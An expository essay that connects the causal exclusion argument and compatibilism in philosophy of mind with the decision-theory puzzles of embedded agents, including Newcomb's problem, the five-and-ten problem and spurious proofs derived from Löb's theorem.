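# Mental causation, free will and the counterfactuals of an agent that is part of physics

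## Two puzzles about acting in a world that physics already settles

Mental causation is the influence of mental states on the physical world, especially on the movements of a body. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the examples of someone who waves because she wishes to greet a friend and someone who sees a Frisbee coming and jumps to catch it. Philosophers care about such cases because mental causes distinguish actions from mere movements. A wink differs from a blink in having an intention among its causes, so if intentions never caused anything, nobody would ever have winked.

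An action counterfactual is a statement of what would happen if an agent took a given action, which may be one it will never take. An example is "If I took the coast road, I would be late." Planning consists largely of comparing such statements, so to specify exactly how an artificial agent should choose, we have to say what makes them true.

Mental causation is a topic in the philosophy of mind, and action counterfactuals come up in the theory of artificial agents. Both are puzzling because an agent is a physical system. If physics already settles what every physical system does, it is hard to see what deciding adds or what options the agent had.

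### How a decision could move an arm

In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to René Descartes, who held that minds are souls with no extension in space, and asked how a soul could move a body. Moving something seemed to her to require contact, and a soul has no surface. Most philosophers have since stopped believing in souls, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), a similar problem remains for mental properties. The problem is now to explain how the fact that a state is a wish or a belief could make any difference to what a body does.

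The difficulty begins with a principle that philosophers call the completeness of the physical: "Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause." In the case of the wave, the muscles contracted because nerves fired, the nerves fired because of earlier activity in the brain, and we can keep tracing causes back without citing anything outside physics. One common defence of the principle is that physicists have never yet needed a separate mental event to explain a physical one. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, however, argues that if completeness conflicts with our everyday explanations, many of which cite beliefs and wishes, then we must reject completeness.

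If completeness holds, though, the firing neurons were enough to raise the arm. Either the wish to greet a friend was a second sufficient cause of the same movement, in which case every human action has two sufficient causes, or it did not cause the movement. Few philosophers like the first option. Andrew Melnyk calls it an "intolerable coincidence" that two independent processes should produce the same effect every time anyone acts. Jaegwon Kim's causal exclusion argument is the version of this worry that has shaped most of the current literature.

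The worry also applies beyond minds, to any property that many different physical arrangements can produce. These include biological and geological properties, and surely "running this program" too. Some philosophers find this encouraging, because nobody seriously doubts that geology has effects. Others reply that the question was always *how* such properties could have effects, and that pointing to more properties with the same problem does not answer it.

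### How to compare actions when only one will happen

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the designer's puzzle with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game through a screen and affects it through a controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, imagine the result of each input, and use the best one. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

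Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve and has no controller for acting on it from outside. Which action she takes is itself a fact about that world. She will take only one action, so, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, "it's not clear what it even means" for her to choose one that is better than the rest.

Alexei goes through the actions a, finds the score f(a) of each, and returns the action with the highest score, which is written arg max f(a). AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, works in the same way. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it could not be part of any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". The word is apt because much of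 the standard mathematics of choice still treats the agent as made of different stuff from the world, as Descartes treated the soul, though most philosophers of mind have given up his view.

Emmy is an *embedded agent*, an agent that is part of the environment it models and acts on. She has no well-defined channels for input and output, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and change herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. All these properties make her hard to design. When she compares actions, the biggest problem is probably that she can study herself as she would study a thermostat, and so can sometimes work out what she is going to do. It is then unclear how to score the other actions she might have taken, and a simple reasoner in her position can reason its way into taking a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill.

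The problem looks silly from outside because any onlooker can see that the $10 is better. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this is easy for the onlooker, who has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. To imagine a different agent facing the same choice, one must first make this separation, and the rest of the world is then a function of whichever agent is put into it. Emmy does not start with the separation. Demski and Garrabrant also argue that it does not help much to call counterfactuals a subjective invention of the agent, because people evidently use some method when they choose the larger sum, and every attempt to formalize that method runs into the same kind of problem. The case interests them because the consequences of an action remain obscure even when everything about the world is known. They are not especially worried that future machines will be unable to make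 this particular choice.

### A chip with four states

We can illustrate both puzzles with a toy machine, a chip running a program that picks one of two banknotes. We can describe the chip as a program, which can pick either $10 or $5, or as a circuit, which can be in any of four states at the moment of choice. Each of these states, p1, p2, p3 and p4, is a complete pattern of voltages. The program picks $10 in p1 and p2, and $5 in p3 and p4. The chip is deterministic, and today it will be in p1.

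Determinism is the thesis that the full state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, people tend to confuse it with fate and with predictability. Fate would mean that the chip gets the $10 whatever it does, whereas under determinism the chip gets the $10 by picking it. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future from the present, but later mathematical work showed that no intelligence inside a world like ours could have the computing power. That limit doesn't remove the designer's problem, because the chip needs to foresee only one fact and may be able to get it from its own source code. Whether our universe is deterministic remains in dispute, but a reliable digital circuit is close enough to deterministic for the puzzle to arise.

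In many physical theories, the present state of the world and the laws together determine the past as well as the future. Under such laws, a world in which the chip is in p3 today has a different past from ours.

The program and the circuit are two descriptions of one machine. Facts about choices *supervene* on facts about voltages if there can be no difference in the choice without some difference in the voltages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. Her copy is not by El Greco and would sell for much less, but it must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes, because that arrangement supervenes on the molecules. Donald Davidson brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970, when he proposed that mental characteristics depend on physical ones in this way. The dependence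 need not hold in reverse, since a chip in p1 and a chip in p2 differ physically but both pick $10.

Philosophers call a higher-level state *multiply realizable* when several different physical states can produce it, and they call those physical states its realizers. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Hilary Putnam made the idea prominent in 1967. He argued that mammals, reptiles and mollusks can all be hungry or in pain, and that their brains are unlikely to share one kind of state when they are. Later arguments relied on a comparison with software, which runs on many kinds of hardware. Some philosophers now suspect that the biological cases are rarer than they look. For example, when experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, the animals could still see. But they saw badly, and their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive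 anatomy of visual cortex, so it is arguable how different the new realizer was. These doubts don't affect the example of the chip, where multiple realizability is stipulated.

The chip is in p1, and the designer asks what would happen if it picked $5. The answer is a counterfactual, a conditional of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case", which describes a hypothetical possibility rather than what is actually so. *Counterfactuals* (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with two sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody shot him, but "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows. The entry also describes a problem that Nelson Goodman raised in 1947 about which facts to hold fixed. To judge that a match would have lit if someone had struck it, we keep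 the facts that there was oxygen and that the match was dry, but we drop the fact that it stayed unlit, even though that fact is logically consistent with a strike. If we say that the facts to keep are those that would still obtain if someone struck the match, we are using a counterfactual to explain counterfactuals.

Determinism makes Goodman's problem harder for the chip. Its earlier state and surroundings, together with the laws, lead to p1, so anyone who imagines it picking $5 has to change the earlier state, the surroundings or the laws. The words "if the chip picked $5" don't specify what to change. They also don't specify whether to imagine p3 or p4, which might differ in heat, timing or what neighbouring circuits read from them.

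A closely related problem arises in debates about free will. A free choice seems to require several possible futures. If determinism is true, the actual past and the laws leave only one, so it seems that nobody could ever have done otherwise. *Compatibilism* is the view that free action, or the ability to do otherwise, is consistent with determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) surveys disagreements among compatibilists about how much they need to defend. Kadri Vihvelin, for example, argues that people can be free to do otherwise even if determinism is true, while Harry Frankfurt argued that moral responsibility doesn't require that freedom. Frankfurt's reply may help with questions about blame, but it is of little use to someone designing an agent that compares options, because such an agent needs options to compare.

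### What an act is evidence for, and what it would bring about

Even if the designer has a list of options, she still has to score them, and decision theorists disagree about how. The usual measure is expected utility, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The probabilities have to depend on the act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely.

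*Evidential decision theory* scores an act by what it is evidence for. It uses ordinary conditional probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

Here S runs over the possible states of the world, P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A, and U is the value of the outcome.

*Causal decision theory* scores an act by what it would bring about. Robert Stalnaker proposed one version in a letter of 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and published it in 1978. It replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual:

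EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A & S)

A > S means "if the agent did A, S would obtain". The formulas usually agree, but they can differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Similarly, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a sign of heads on the next toss but does not cause it.

The standard case of disagreement is Newcomb's problem. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophy and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. In the problem, an agent has "enormous confidence" in a being's power to predict her choices. In front of her are a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. The being has already made its prediction. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both.

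| | Being predicted one box | Being predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), the being is right 90 percent of the time. On the evidential theory, taking one box is then worth 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.9 × $1,000 plus 0.1 × $1,001,000, or $101,000. The evidential theory therefore recommends taking one box, and would do so at any accuracy above 50.05 percent.

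The causal theorist points out that the money is already in the opaque box or it is not. Let q be the probability that the being predicted one box. Nothing the agent does now can change q. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the agent should take both.

One-boxers point out that people who take one box tend to leave rich. Causal theorists answer that the problem is rigged to reward irrationality. Some add that, before the being makes its prediction, a sensible person would cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is a mistake once the boxes are in place. Howard Sobel holds that even if the predictor is perfect, someone who takes one box and finds the million would have done better by taking both. Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot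 settle the matter. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that Newcomb cases support the causal theory but that other cases, devised by Arif Ahmed, support the evidential one, and that getting all of them right takes a new account.

The story is plausible for a program, because another system might read its source code or run a copy of it. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether one of two robots with the same code and the same experiences should act as if its decision controlled both robots.

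Neither formula, as it stands, helps the designer with the chip. The conditional probability P(S | A) has P(A) as its denominator, so it is undefined for an agent that is certain it will not do A. The counterfactual A > S can still be true or false then, but the designer has to determine which, and that was the original difficulty with a chip on its way to p1.

Philosophers have long defended the claims that minds cause things and that people have real alternatives, even if every movement has a complete physical cause. Such a defence might give the designer the rule she lacks, one that takes the chip, its program and its surroundings and returns what would happen if the chip picked $5. Or it might show only that picking the $10 is a genuine choice with genuine effects, in which case she could accept it and still not know what to write in the program.

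## Why an agent that can predict itself misjudges its alternatives

The most obvious program for the chip would work out what follows from taking each banknote and choose the one with the better result. It could use probability or logic, but both methods can fail if the chip can find out what it is going to do. The failure with logic is rather surprising, because a chip that never makes an invalid inference can still end up with the smaller banknote.

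Researchers call this the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent may take $5 or $10, and all it cares about is how much money it gets.

### Conditioning on an action that will not happen

An agent that uses conditional probabilities scores the $5 by asking how likely it is to get some sum S, given that it takes the $5:

P(S | takes $5) = P(S and takes $5) / P(takes $5)

If the agent is certain that it will take the $10, both terms on the right are zero, and 0/0 has no value.

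Demski and Garrabrant point out that an ideal Bayesian reasoner can hardly avoid this certainty. It gives probability 1 to every logical truth, and the output of a deterministic program follows logically from its code, so if the reasoner knows its own code, it knows its own action. Real reasoners miss many logical truths, but they may still work out what they will do.

An agent that allows for hardware failure gives no alternative a probability of zero, but its estimates of those alternatives may still be useless. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that is almost sure to take a bad action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes the best action, its circuits are probably faulty, and it should pay a good deal to have someone reset it.

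Suppose that the chip is on course to take the $5, and that it would take the $10 only after radiation damage that costs $50 to repair. Given that it takes the $10, it ends up with $10 − $50 = −$40, so the $5 scores higher. These probabilities correctly describe what the chip could infer from learning that it had taken the $10. But the chip needed to know what taking the $10 would cause, and that does not include radiation damage.

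An agent's own behaviour is evidence about how similar agents will behave, so a good model of itself helps it to predict them. A designer who stopped the agent from predicting itself at all would lose this benefit. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead describes agents designed to predict their own actions along with their future observations.

### A proof that the $10 is worthless

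An agent that relies on proofs doesn't have to divide by anything. Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a workshop in December 2013, traces the problem to a design by Vladimir Slepnev. Slepnev's agent tries to prove a sentence of the form "if I take this action, I get n" for every action open to it, and then takes the action with the highest n. Demski and Garrabrant use a simpler agent, A, in a universe, U, that pays out whichever banknote A takes:

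```
A():
    for a long time, look for proofs of
        (A() = 5 → U() = m) and (A() = 10 → U() = n)
        where m and n are each 0, 5 or 10
    if some proof has m > n, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

The arrow means "if … then". A and U can refer to their own code and each other's by *quining*, a technique that lets a program contain a full description of itself.

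If the search is long enough, A always takes the $5, even though it can easily prove that the $5 leads to 5 and the $10 leads to 10. In that proof m is smaller than n, so it does not favour the $5, and A falls back on the $10 only if it finds no proof that does.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and to formal systems that extend it. Let X be any sentence. If the system can prove "if X is provable, then X", it can prove X. In symbols, with □X for "X is provable":

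□(□X → X) → □X

Unless it is inconsistent, the system can't prove "if X is provable, then X" for every X, though most people would expect it to, since this only means that whatever the system proves is true. For example, if the system could prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5", then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. For any X, logicians can construct a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if L is provable, then X". Suppose that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then X" is provable, and so is the fact that L is provable. From these two the system can prove X, so if L is provable, X is provable. Assume that the system also proves "if X is provable, then X". It follows that if L is provable, then X. This statement is equivalent to L, so the system proves L, and therefore also proves X.

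To apply this to the banknotes, let W be the sentence "if A takes the $5 it gets 5, and if A takes the $10 it gets 0".

1. Suppose that W is provable.
2. A's search turns up a proof with m greater than n, so A takes the $5.
3. U pays 5, which makes the first half of W true.
4. A does not take the $10. The second half of W therefore has a false "if" clause, and this makes it true.
5. Both halves hold. So if W is provable, W is true.
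6. This reasoning relies only on the code of A and U, so the system can carry it out too. It proves "if W is provable, then W".
7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves W. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Step 4 is odd because of how classical logic treats "if B then C". The sentence is false only when B is true and C is false, so it is true whenever B is false. For an agent that takes the $5, "if I take the $10, I get 0" is true, and so is "if I take the $10, the moon will explode". This convention is harmless in ordinary mathematics, but it makes the arrow a poor substitute for the "would" in "what would happen if I took the $10?"

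Demski and Garrabrant call A's proof of W a *spurious proof*. More generally, a *spurious counterfactual* is a false verdict about an action that holds only because the agent will not take that action.

Step 2 assumes that the proof is short enough for A to find. Any actual search has a limit, and Löb's theorem doesn't bound the length of the proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for limited searches. Roughly, let w(k) be the sentence W for an agent whose search limit depends on k. If the system proves that, for every k, the existence of a proof of w(k) within the limit implies w(k), then it proves w(k) for every k above some threshold. The proof for a particular k need not be much longer than k written out in digits, so an agent with a large enough limit will find it.

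Critch also gives an example that people's intuitions get wrong. A program called FairBot plays a game against another program and cooperates if it can prove, within a set limit on its search, that the other will cooperate. If the limit is high enough, two FairBots playing each other both find a proof and cooperate, through the same kind of loop that costs A five dollars. Critch had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists asked what two FairBots would do, and all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first. It can seem that each FairBot must wait for the other, so that both searches reach the limit and neither cooperates.

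### Why thinking longer does not help

Thinking for longer would not help A, because it has made no mistake in logic. W is true and the proof is valid. A can also prove the sentence "if A takes the $10, it gets 10", which gives the real payoff, but this does not contradict W. Together, the two sentences imply only that A does not take the $10, which is correct. Experience can't help either, because A never takes the $10 and so never sees what it pays.

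Agents that learn probabilities can get stuck in a similar way. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that takes its probabilities from a kind of betting market on mathematical statements, where the traders are programs. One trader can push down the estimated value of an action. The agent then avoids the action, so the trader loses no money and can repeat this in the next round. Remedies such as making the agent try each action occasionally have their own problems.

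Löb's theorem doesn't make the mirror image of W, "if A takes the $10 it gets 10, and if A takes the $5 it gets 0", provable in the same way. Eigil Rischel and another reader explained why in the comments on *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018). A takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 is better, but it takes the $10 only if it finds no such proof. If the mirror-image sentence were provable, a proof that the $5 is better could exist only in an inconsistent system. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. It therefore can't rule out a proof that the $5 is better, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

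The bias towards the $5 thus comes from A's code, which makes the $10 only a default. A fairer agent would act on the first proof it finds in favour of either banknote, so its choice would depend on the order of its search. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because U is so simple that the direct proof in favour of the $10 is very short.

This works less well in a more complicated world. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev considers a universe that runs a long computation before it pays out for the better action. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which agents of this sort are meant to implement.) A proof that works out the actual payoff has to follow the computation to its end. A spurious proof can be much shorter, because it needs only the fact that the agent will not take the better action. Slepnev adds that if the long computation paid 0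 instead of 10, the agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof. A designer who saw only the choice would have no reason to suspect that the proof behind it was spurious.

His main example is more alarming. The agent acts on any valid proof that a second program gives it, and the second program can choose its proofs so that the agent takes the worse action. Checking the proofs for errors does not protect the agent, because they are all valid. Demski thinks a designer could easily build in such a bias by accident. People who write theorem provers usually think of the proofs as a fixed collection to search through, and do not expect the search order to affect which theorems are true. Garrabrant conjectured informally that proof length could help identify the genuine counterfactuals, but *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*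 describes a case where that fails.

Fallenstein argues that the problem comes from comparing actions. Suppose an agent looks for any action that it can prove will bring in at least $7, and takes it. This agent is safe because it relies only on a conditional about the action it takes, whose "if" clause is therefore true. But an agent that leaves a fallback option only for something provably better must also prove a sentence about the fallback. If it then leaves the fallback, that sentence may be true only because its "if" clause is false. A is an agent of this type, with the $10 as its fallback.

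### Whether the agent has gone wrong at all

Ian Televan, commenting on *Decision Theory*, objected that A does just what its code specifies, which is to return 5 if it finds a certain kind of proof, not to maximize anything. Demski replied that a designer wants an agent that does well, and that someone who had never heard of spurious proofs might well write this one. Something like it was once a serious proposal.

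Another commenter suggested that an agent could examine its own algorithm, see that it takes the $10, and stop there. On this view, there is no fact about what would happen if it took the $5, because anything that took the $5 would be a different agent. Vladimir Nesov asked what the agent should do if it found that its algorithm takes the $5. I think this is a good reply, because an agent that follows its own prediction will be right whichever banknote it predicts, so the prediction gives it no reason to prefer either one.

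Even if agents invent their counterfactuals, people seem to invent harmless ones. Demski and Garrabrant consider a person who knows that she will take the $10. If she tries to picture taking the $5, she may come up with something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind. This does no harm, because she takes the $10 anyway. A formal agent can instead be about to take the $5 and believe something equally absurd about taking the $10. It seems hard for a person to get into that position.

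Televan guessed that this is because, when he imagines his options, he is "selectively blind" to some details, including the fact that he is determined to choose the best one. Demski found this plausible and said the problem is then to formalize the blindness so that it reliably gives good results. This is close to Goodman's problem of which facts to hold fixed, but here some of the facts are about the agent itself.

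### Five tests for a definition

These failures suggest five conditions that a workable definition of action counterfactuals should meet. The problems behind them come from the literature, mainly from Demski and Garrabrant and from Soares and Fallenstein, but the list is this report's own summary, made for judging the philosophers' proposals.

1. The definition gives a verdict on an action even when the agent knows that it will not take it. Conditional probability fails this test, because it gives 0/0.

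2. The verdicts are sensible. Taking the $5 should come out as worth $5, and taking the $10 as worth $10. The cosmic-ray agent has a verdict on every action, but some of its verdicts are bad. It is hard to say in general what "sensible" means without already having the right counterfactuals, though nobody disputes the values of the banknotes. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* proposes a framework in which the successful agents are the ones whose counterfactuals are good.

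3. The agent can compute the verdicts from inside the world, without a designer to mark where the agent stops and the rest begins. Demski grants that the five-and-ten problem disappears if the agent ignores its own code and thinks only about its surroundings. But then someone has already drawn the boundary. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a commenter makes the same complaint about a proposal that hides the agent's source code from its proof system.

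4. A wrong verdict does not make itself true. A's low opinion of the $10 is the reason why it never takes the $10, and the fact that it never takes the $10 is what makes the low opinion provable. Overrating an action is usually less of a trap, since an agent that overrates an action will tend to take it and find out. LessWrong's *Spurious Counterfactuals*, an entry on the forum where much of this discussion took place, accordingly defines the term to cover only verdicts that are too low.

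5. The verdicts are right when the world contains copies of the agent, or others who can predict it.

The boundary in the third test may be harder to draw than it looks. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate model of the world would contain transistors, perhaps spread over several machines, rather than "the agent's action" as a basic item. A model that ignored the transistors and treated the action as a single unit could leave out some of its effects. For example, some actions take more computation than others and might make the machine overheat.

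Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the fifth test with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the same deterministic program. Each copy chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If one copy compares its options while holding fixed the probability p that the other cooperates, its expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so defecting looks better whatever p is. But the two copies must make the same choice, so either both get 2 or both get 1. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent in this position should cooperate.

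Agents that cooperate can do better on average even when the copy is imperfect. Against an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 90 percent of the time, agents that cooperate get 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and agents that defect get 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Many causal decision theorists would still defect, even against an exact copy, because neither player's choice affects the other's. The right verdict is therefore disputed, as in Newcomb's problem, and the two sides may disagree about whether a definition passes the fifth test.

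An agent that seemed immune to the spurious proof can become vulnerable to it again when it has a copy. Garrabrant imagines an agent with a twin that runs the same code and faces the same two banknotes. If the two choose differently, both get nothing. The agent disregards any proof about its own action, because there is always a chance it will do something else. But it can still use Löb's theorem to prove that its twin takes the $5, and infer that taking the $10 would get it nothing. It can also prove that the twins always match, which favours the $10. If the designer has programmed it to take the $5 when its proofs conflict, both twins take the $5.

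## The causal exclusion argument, premise by premise

Jaegwon Kim set out the causal exclusion argument in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and refined it in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). In the later book, he describes his target as *nonreductive physicalism*, the view that mental properties depend wholly on physical ones without being identical to them. Many philosophers hold this view because of multiple realizability. For example, "picks $10" doesn't seem to be identical to p1, because a chip in p2 also picks $10.

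According to Kim, mental properties can't have effects if all four of these claims are true:

1. *Distinctness.* Mental properties are not identical to physical properties.
2. *Supervenience.* Whenever something has a mental property, it has some physical property that guarantees it, so that anything else with that physical property would have the mental one too.
3. *Closure.* Any physical event that has a cause at a time t has a physical cause at t.
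4. *Exclusion.* If an event has a sufficient cause at t, no other event at t is also a cause of it, unless this is a genuine case of overdetermination.

*Overdetermination* occurs when an effect has two causes, each sufficient on its own, as when two members of a firing squad hit the prisoner at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him.

Closure is Kim's version of the completeness of the physical. It allows a wish to cause an arm to rise, as long as the rising also has a physical cause at the time of the wish. Kim avoided the stronger claim that physical events have only physical causes, because he thought it would rule out mental causation before the argument started. Exclusion doesn't mention minds or favour physical causes over mental ones, but combined with Closure it makes trouble for mental causation.

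### From M to M*, and from M to P*

Suppose a headache, M, causes a wish for an aspirin, M*. By supervenience, the wish has a physical base in the brain, P*. Once P* is there, the wish has to be there too, whatever happened earlier, so it is unclear what the headache contributed.

Suppose a headache causes a wish, and the wish's physical base, P*, also determines the wish. Kim thinks the only good way to reconcile these claims is to say that the headache caused the wish by causing P*. To make a painting more beautiful, you have to change the paint, and to relieve a headache, you have to do something to the brain. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, accepts Kim's answer but sees no tension between the two claims, because the headache comes before the wish, while P* determines it at the physical level. If Kim's answer is right, one mental state can cause another only by causing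 something physical.

The headache, M, has its own physical base, P. Since P is sufficient for M and M is sufficient for P*, P is sufficient for P*, and so seems to be a cause of it. P* then has two distinct causes, M and P, which occur at the same time. By exclusion, we must reject one of them as a cause. We reject M, because if we rejected P, P* would still need a physical cause at that time, by closure, and we would face the same choice again.

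This leaves P causing P*, while M and M* merely accompany them. Kim compares M and M* to two successive shadows of a moving car. The second regularly follows the first, but the first does not cause it.

Kim also gives a shorter version, which derives a physical cause of P* directly from closure without mentioning the base of M. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The "Supervenience Argument"*, reconstruct both versions line by line. They find that the shorter one needs an extra assumption, that this physical cause and M do not overdetermine P*. The longer one doesn't need closure, because the claim that M causes P* has already led to a contradiction before Kim introduces closure.

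We can make the same argument about the chip. Suppose the program logs its choice in memory, and q is the pattern of voltages that stores the entry "$10".

```
picks $10  (M)  ---- causes? ---->  logs $10  (M*)
    |                                   |
 realizer                            realizer
    |                                   |
   p1  (P)      ---- causes ----->     q  (P*)
```

The program's choice seems to cause the log entry. The chip can log "$10" only by setting its memory to q, and p1 is enough to produce q, given the wiring. An engineer with the circuit diagram could work out q from p1 without knowing that the chip runs a program. By exclusion, the program's choice caused neither q nor the log entry.

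### If the decision just is the voltages

Kim would probably not have accepted this conclusion about the chip, because he gives up distinctness. He thinks every physicalist should accept closure and supervenience, and he doesn't see how anyone could successfully challenge exclusion.

His alternative is *functional reduction*. We first define a mental property by its causal role. For example, being in pain might mean being in some state that is caused by tissue damage and causes winces and groans. We then look for the physical state that plays this role in a given kind of creature. If it is brain state Q in humans, then a particular human pain is an occurrence of Q and has all its causal powers. A different state may play the role in another species, but that doesn't prevent a reduction for humans.

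The chip's choice is easy to reduce. To pick $10 is to be in a state that makes the chip take the $10, and today p1 is that state. So today's choice is the occurrence of p1, and it caused the log entry because p1 did. Kim thought beliefs and other cognitive states could probably be reduced in this way, so he was not a sceptic about decisions. But he thought no causal definition could capture the felt quality of experience, because two people's colour experiences might be swapped without any difference in causal role.

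A drawback of functional reduction is that it leaves pain in general as causally mixed as its realizers, and Kim concludes that pain lacks the unity scientists expect of a natural kind. "Picks $10" likewise covers p1 and p2, which may differ in heat and timing. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, follows Elliott Sober in thinking that this matters less than many philosophers suppose. We can define "picks $10" as "is in p1 or p2", work out what the circuit does in each case, and deduce that a chip that picks $10 gets $10. On Butterfield's view, this deduction can explain the general law despite containing an "or".

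Another option is to say that M and P are different properties of a single event. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri argue that Kim's stated premises are consistent with this, because exclusion is about events and distinctness is about properties. If the M event is also the P event, then P* has only one cause, and exclusion doesn't rule it out. They show that the premises, taken strictly, even prove that there is only one event. To reach his own conclusion, Kim has to add his 1976 theory of events, in which an event is an object's having a property at a time, and different properties make for different events. Classic nonreductive physicalists such as Donald Davidson would have rejected this addition, because they thought that each mental event was a physical event.

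The theory also fits badly with exclusion. Killing and murdering are different properties, so on this theory Brutus's killing of Caesar and his murder of Caesar should be two events. Both caused Calpurnia's grief, but they didn't overdetermine it, because there could not have been a murder without a killing. Exclusion then implies that they were one event. Kim could reply that only some properties distinguish events, but he would have to say which ones, and whether mental properties are among them.

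Even if there is only one event, Kim can ask which of its properties mattered. Block uses Fred Dretske's example of a singer who breaks a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet". The pitch and loudness of the sound break the glass, and the meaning of the words is irrelevant. Perhaps p1 set the memory to q because of its physical properties, and the fact that it was also a choice of $10 was just as irrelevant. To establish this, Kim would need an exclusion principle for properties. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri think the more plausible version covers only properties that are independent of each other, and M and P are not independent, because M supervenes on P.

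### Two causes without a firing squad

In his 1998 book, which Block quotes, Kim objected to the proposal that P* harmlessly has two sufficient causes, M and P. M would then have to be able to cause P* without P. In a world that lacks P but is otherwise as much like ours as possible, he argued, a mental event would cause a physical event that had no physical cause, which violates closure.

Block replies with an example in which Cain strangles Abel. If the brothers had eaten different portions of the same foods for ten years, their bodies would have consisted mainly of different molecules. Cain would still have strangled Abel, and Abel's death would still have had a physical cause. Similarly, if the chip had picked the $10 without being in p1, it would have been in p2, and p2 would have been the physical cause, so neither case violates closure.

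By 2005 Kim had another reason for setting overdetermination aside. Overdetermination usually involves separate and independent causal chains, and M and P don't provide these because M supervenes on P. He concludes that P* has only one cause. Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, agrees that M and P do not overdetermine P*, but concludes that if both are sufficient causes, exclusion is false.

To avoid simply asserting this, she proposes a test. Two causes m and p overdetermine an effect e only if both of these are true:

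- (O1) If m had happened without p, e would still have happened.
- (O2) If p had happened without m, e would still have happened.

Neither conditional may be true merely because its "if" clause is impossible. On the usual account, an impossible "if" clause makes a counterfactual true by default, or *vacuous*. In the firing squad case, both conditionals are true and neither is vacuous. Martin Jones raised an awkward case in which a squeamish marksman, Billy, fires at the prisoner only if he sees that Suzy has fired, and otherwise fires into the air. If Billy had fired without Suzy, the prisoner would have lived, so one conditional is false even though two bullets hit him. Bennett suggests that the relevant cause is Billy's firing *at the prisoner*, and with this change the test gives the right result.

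Let m be a pain, p its physical cause and e a hand jerking back from a stove. If p includes enough of the brain and its surroundings to guarantee the pain, p can't happen without m, and O2 is vacuous. If p is only the firing of certain nerve fibres, it could happen without pain, for example in a petri dish. But fibres in a dish would not move a hand, so O2 is false. On either reading, the pain and p do not overdetermine the movement.

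The same is true of the chip. If p1 is the complete pattern of voltages, the chip can't be in p1 without picking $10. If p1 is only the voltages in a few transistors, it could occur in a chip with different wiring, but it would probably not put "$10" in that chip's memory.

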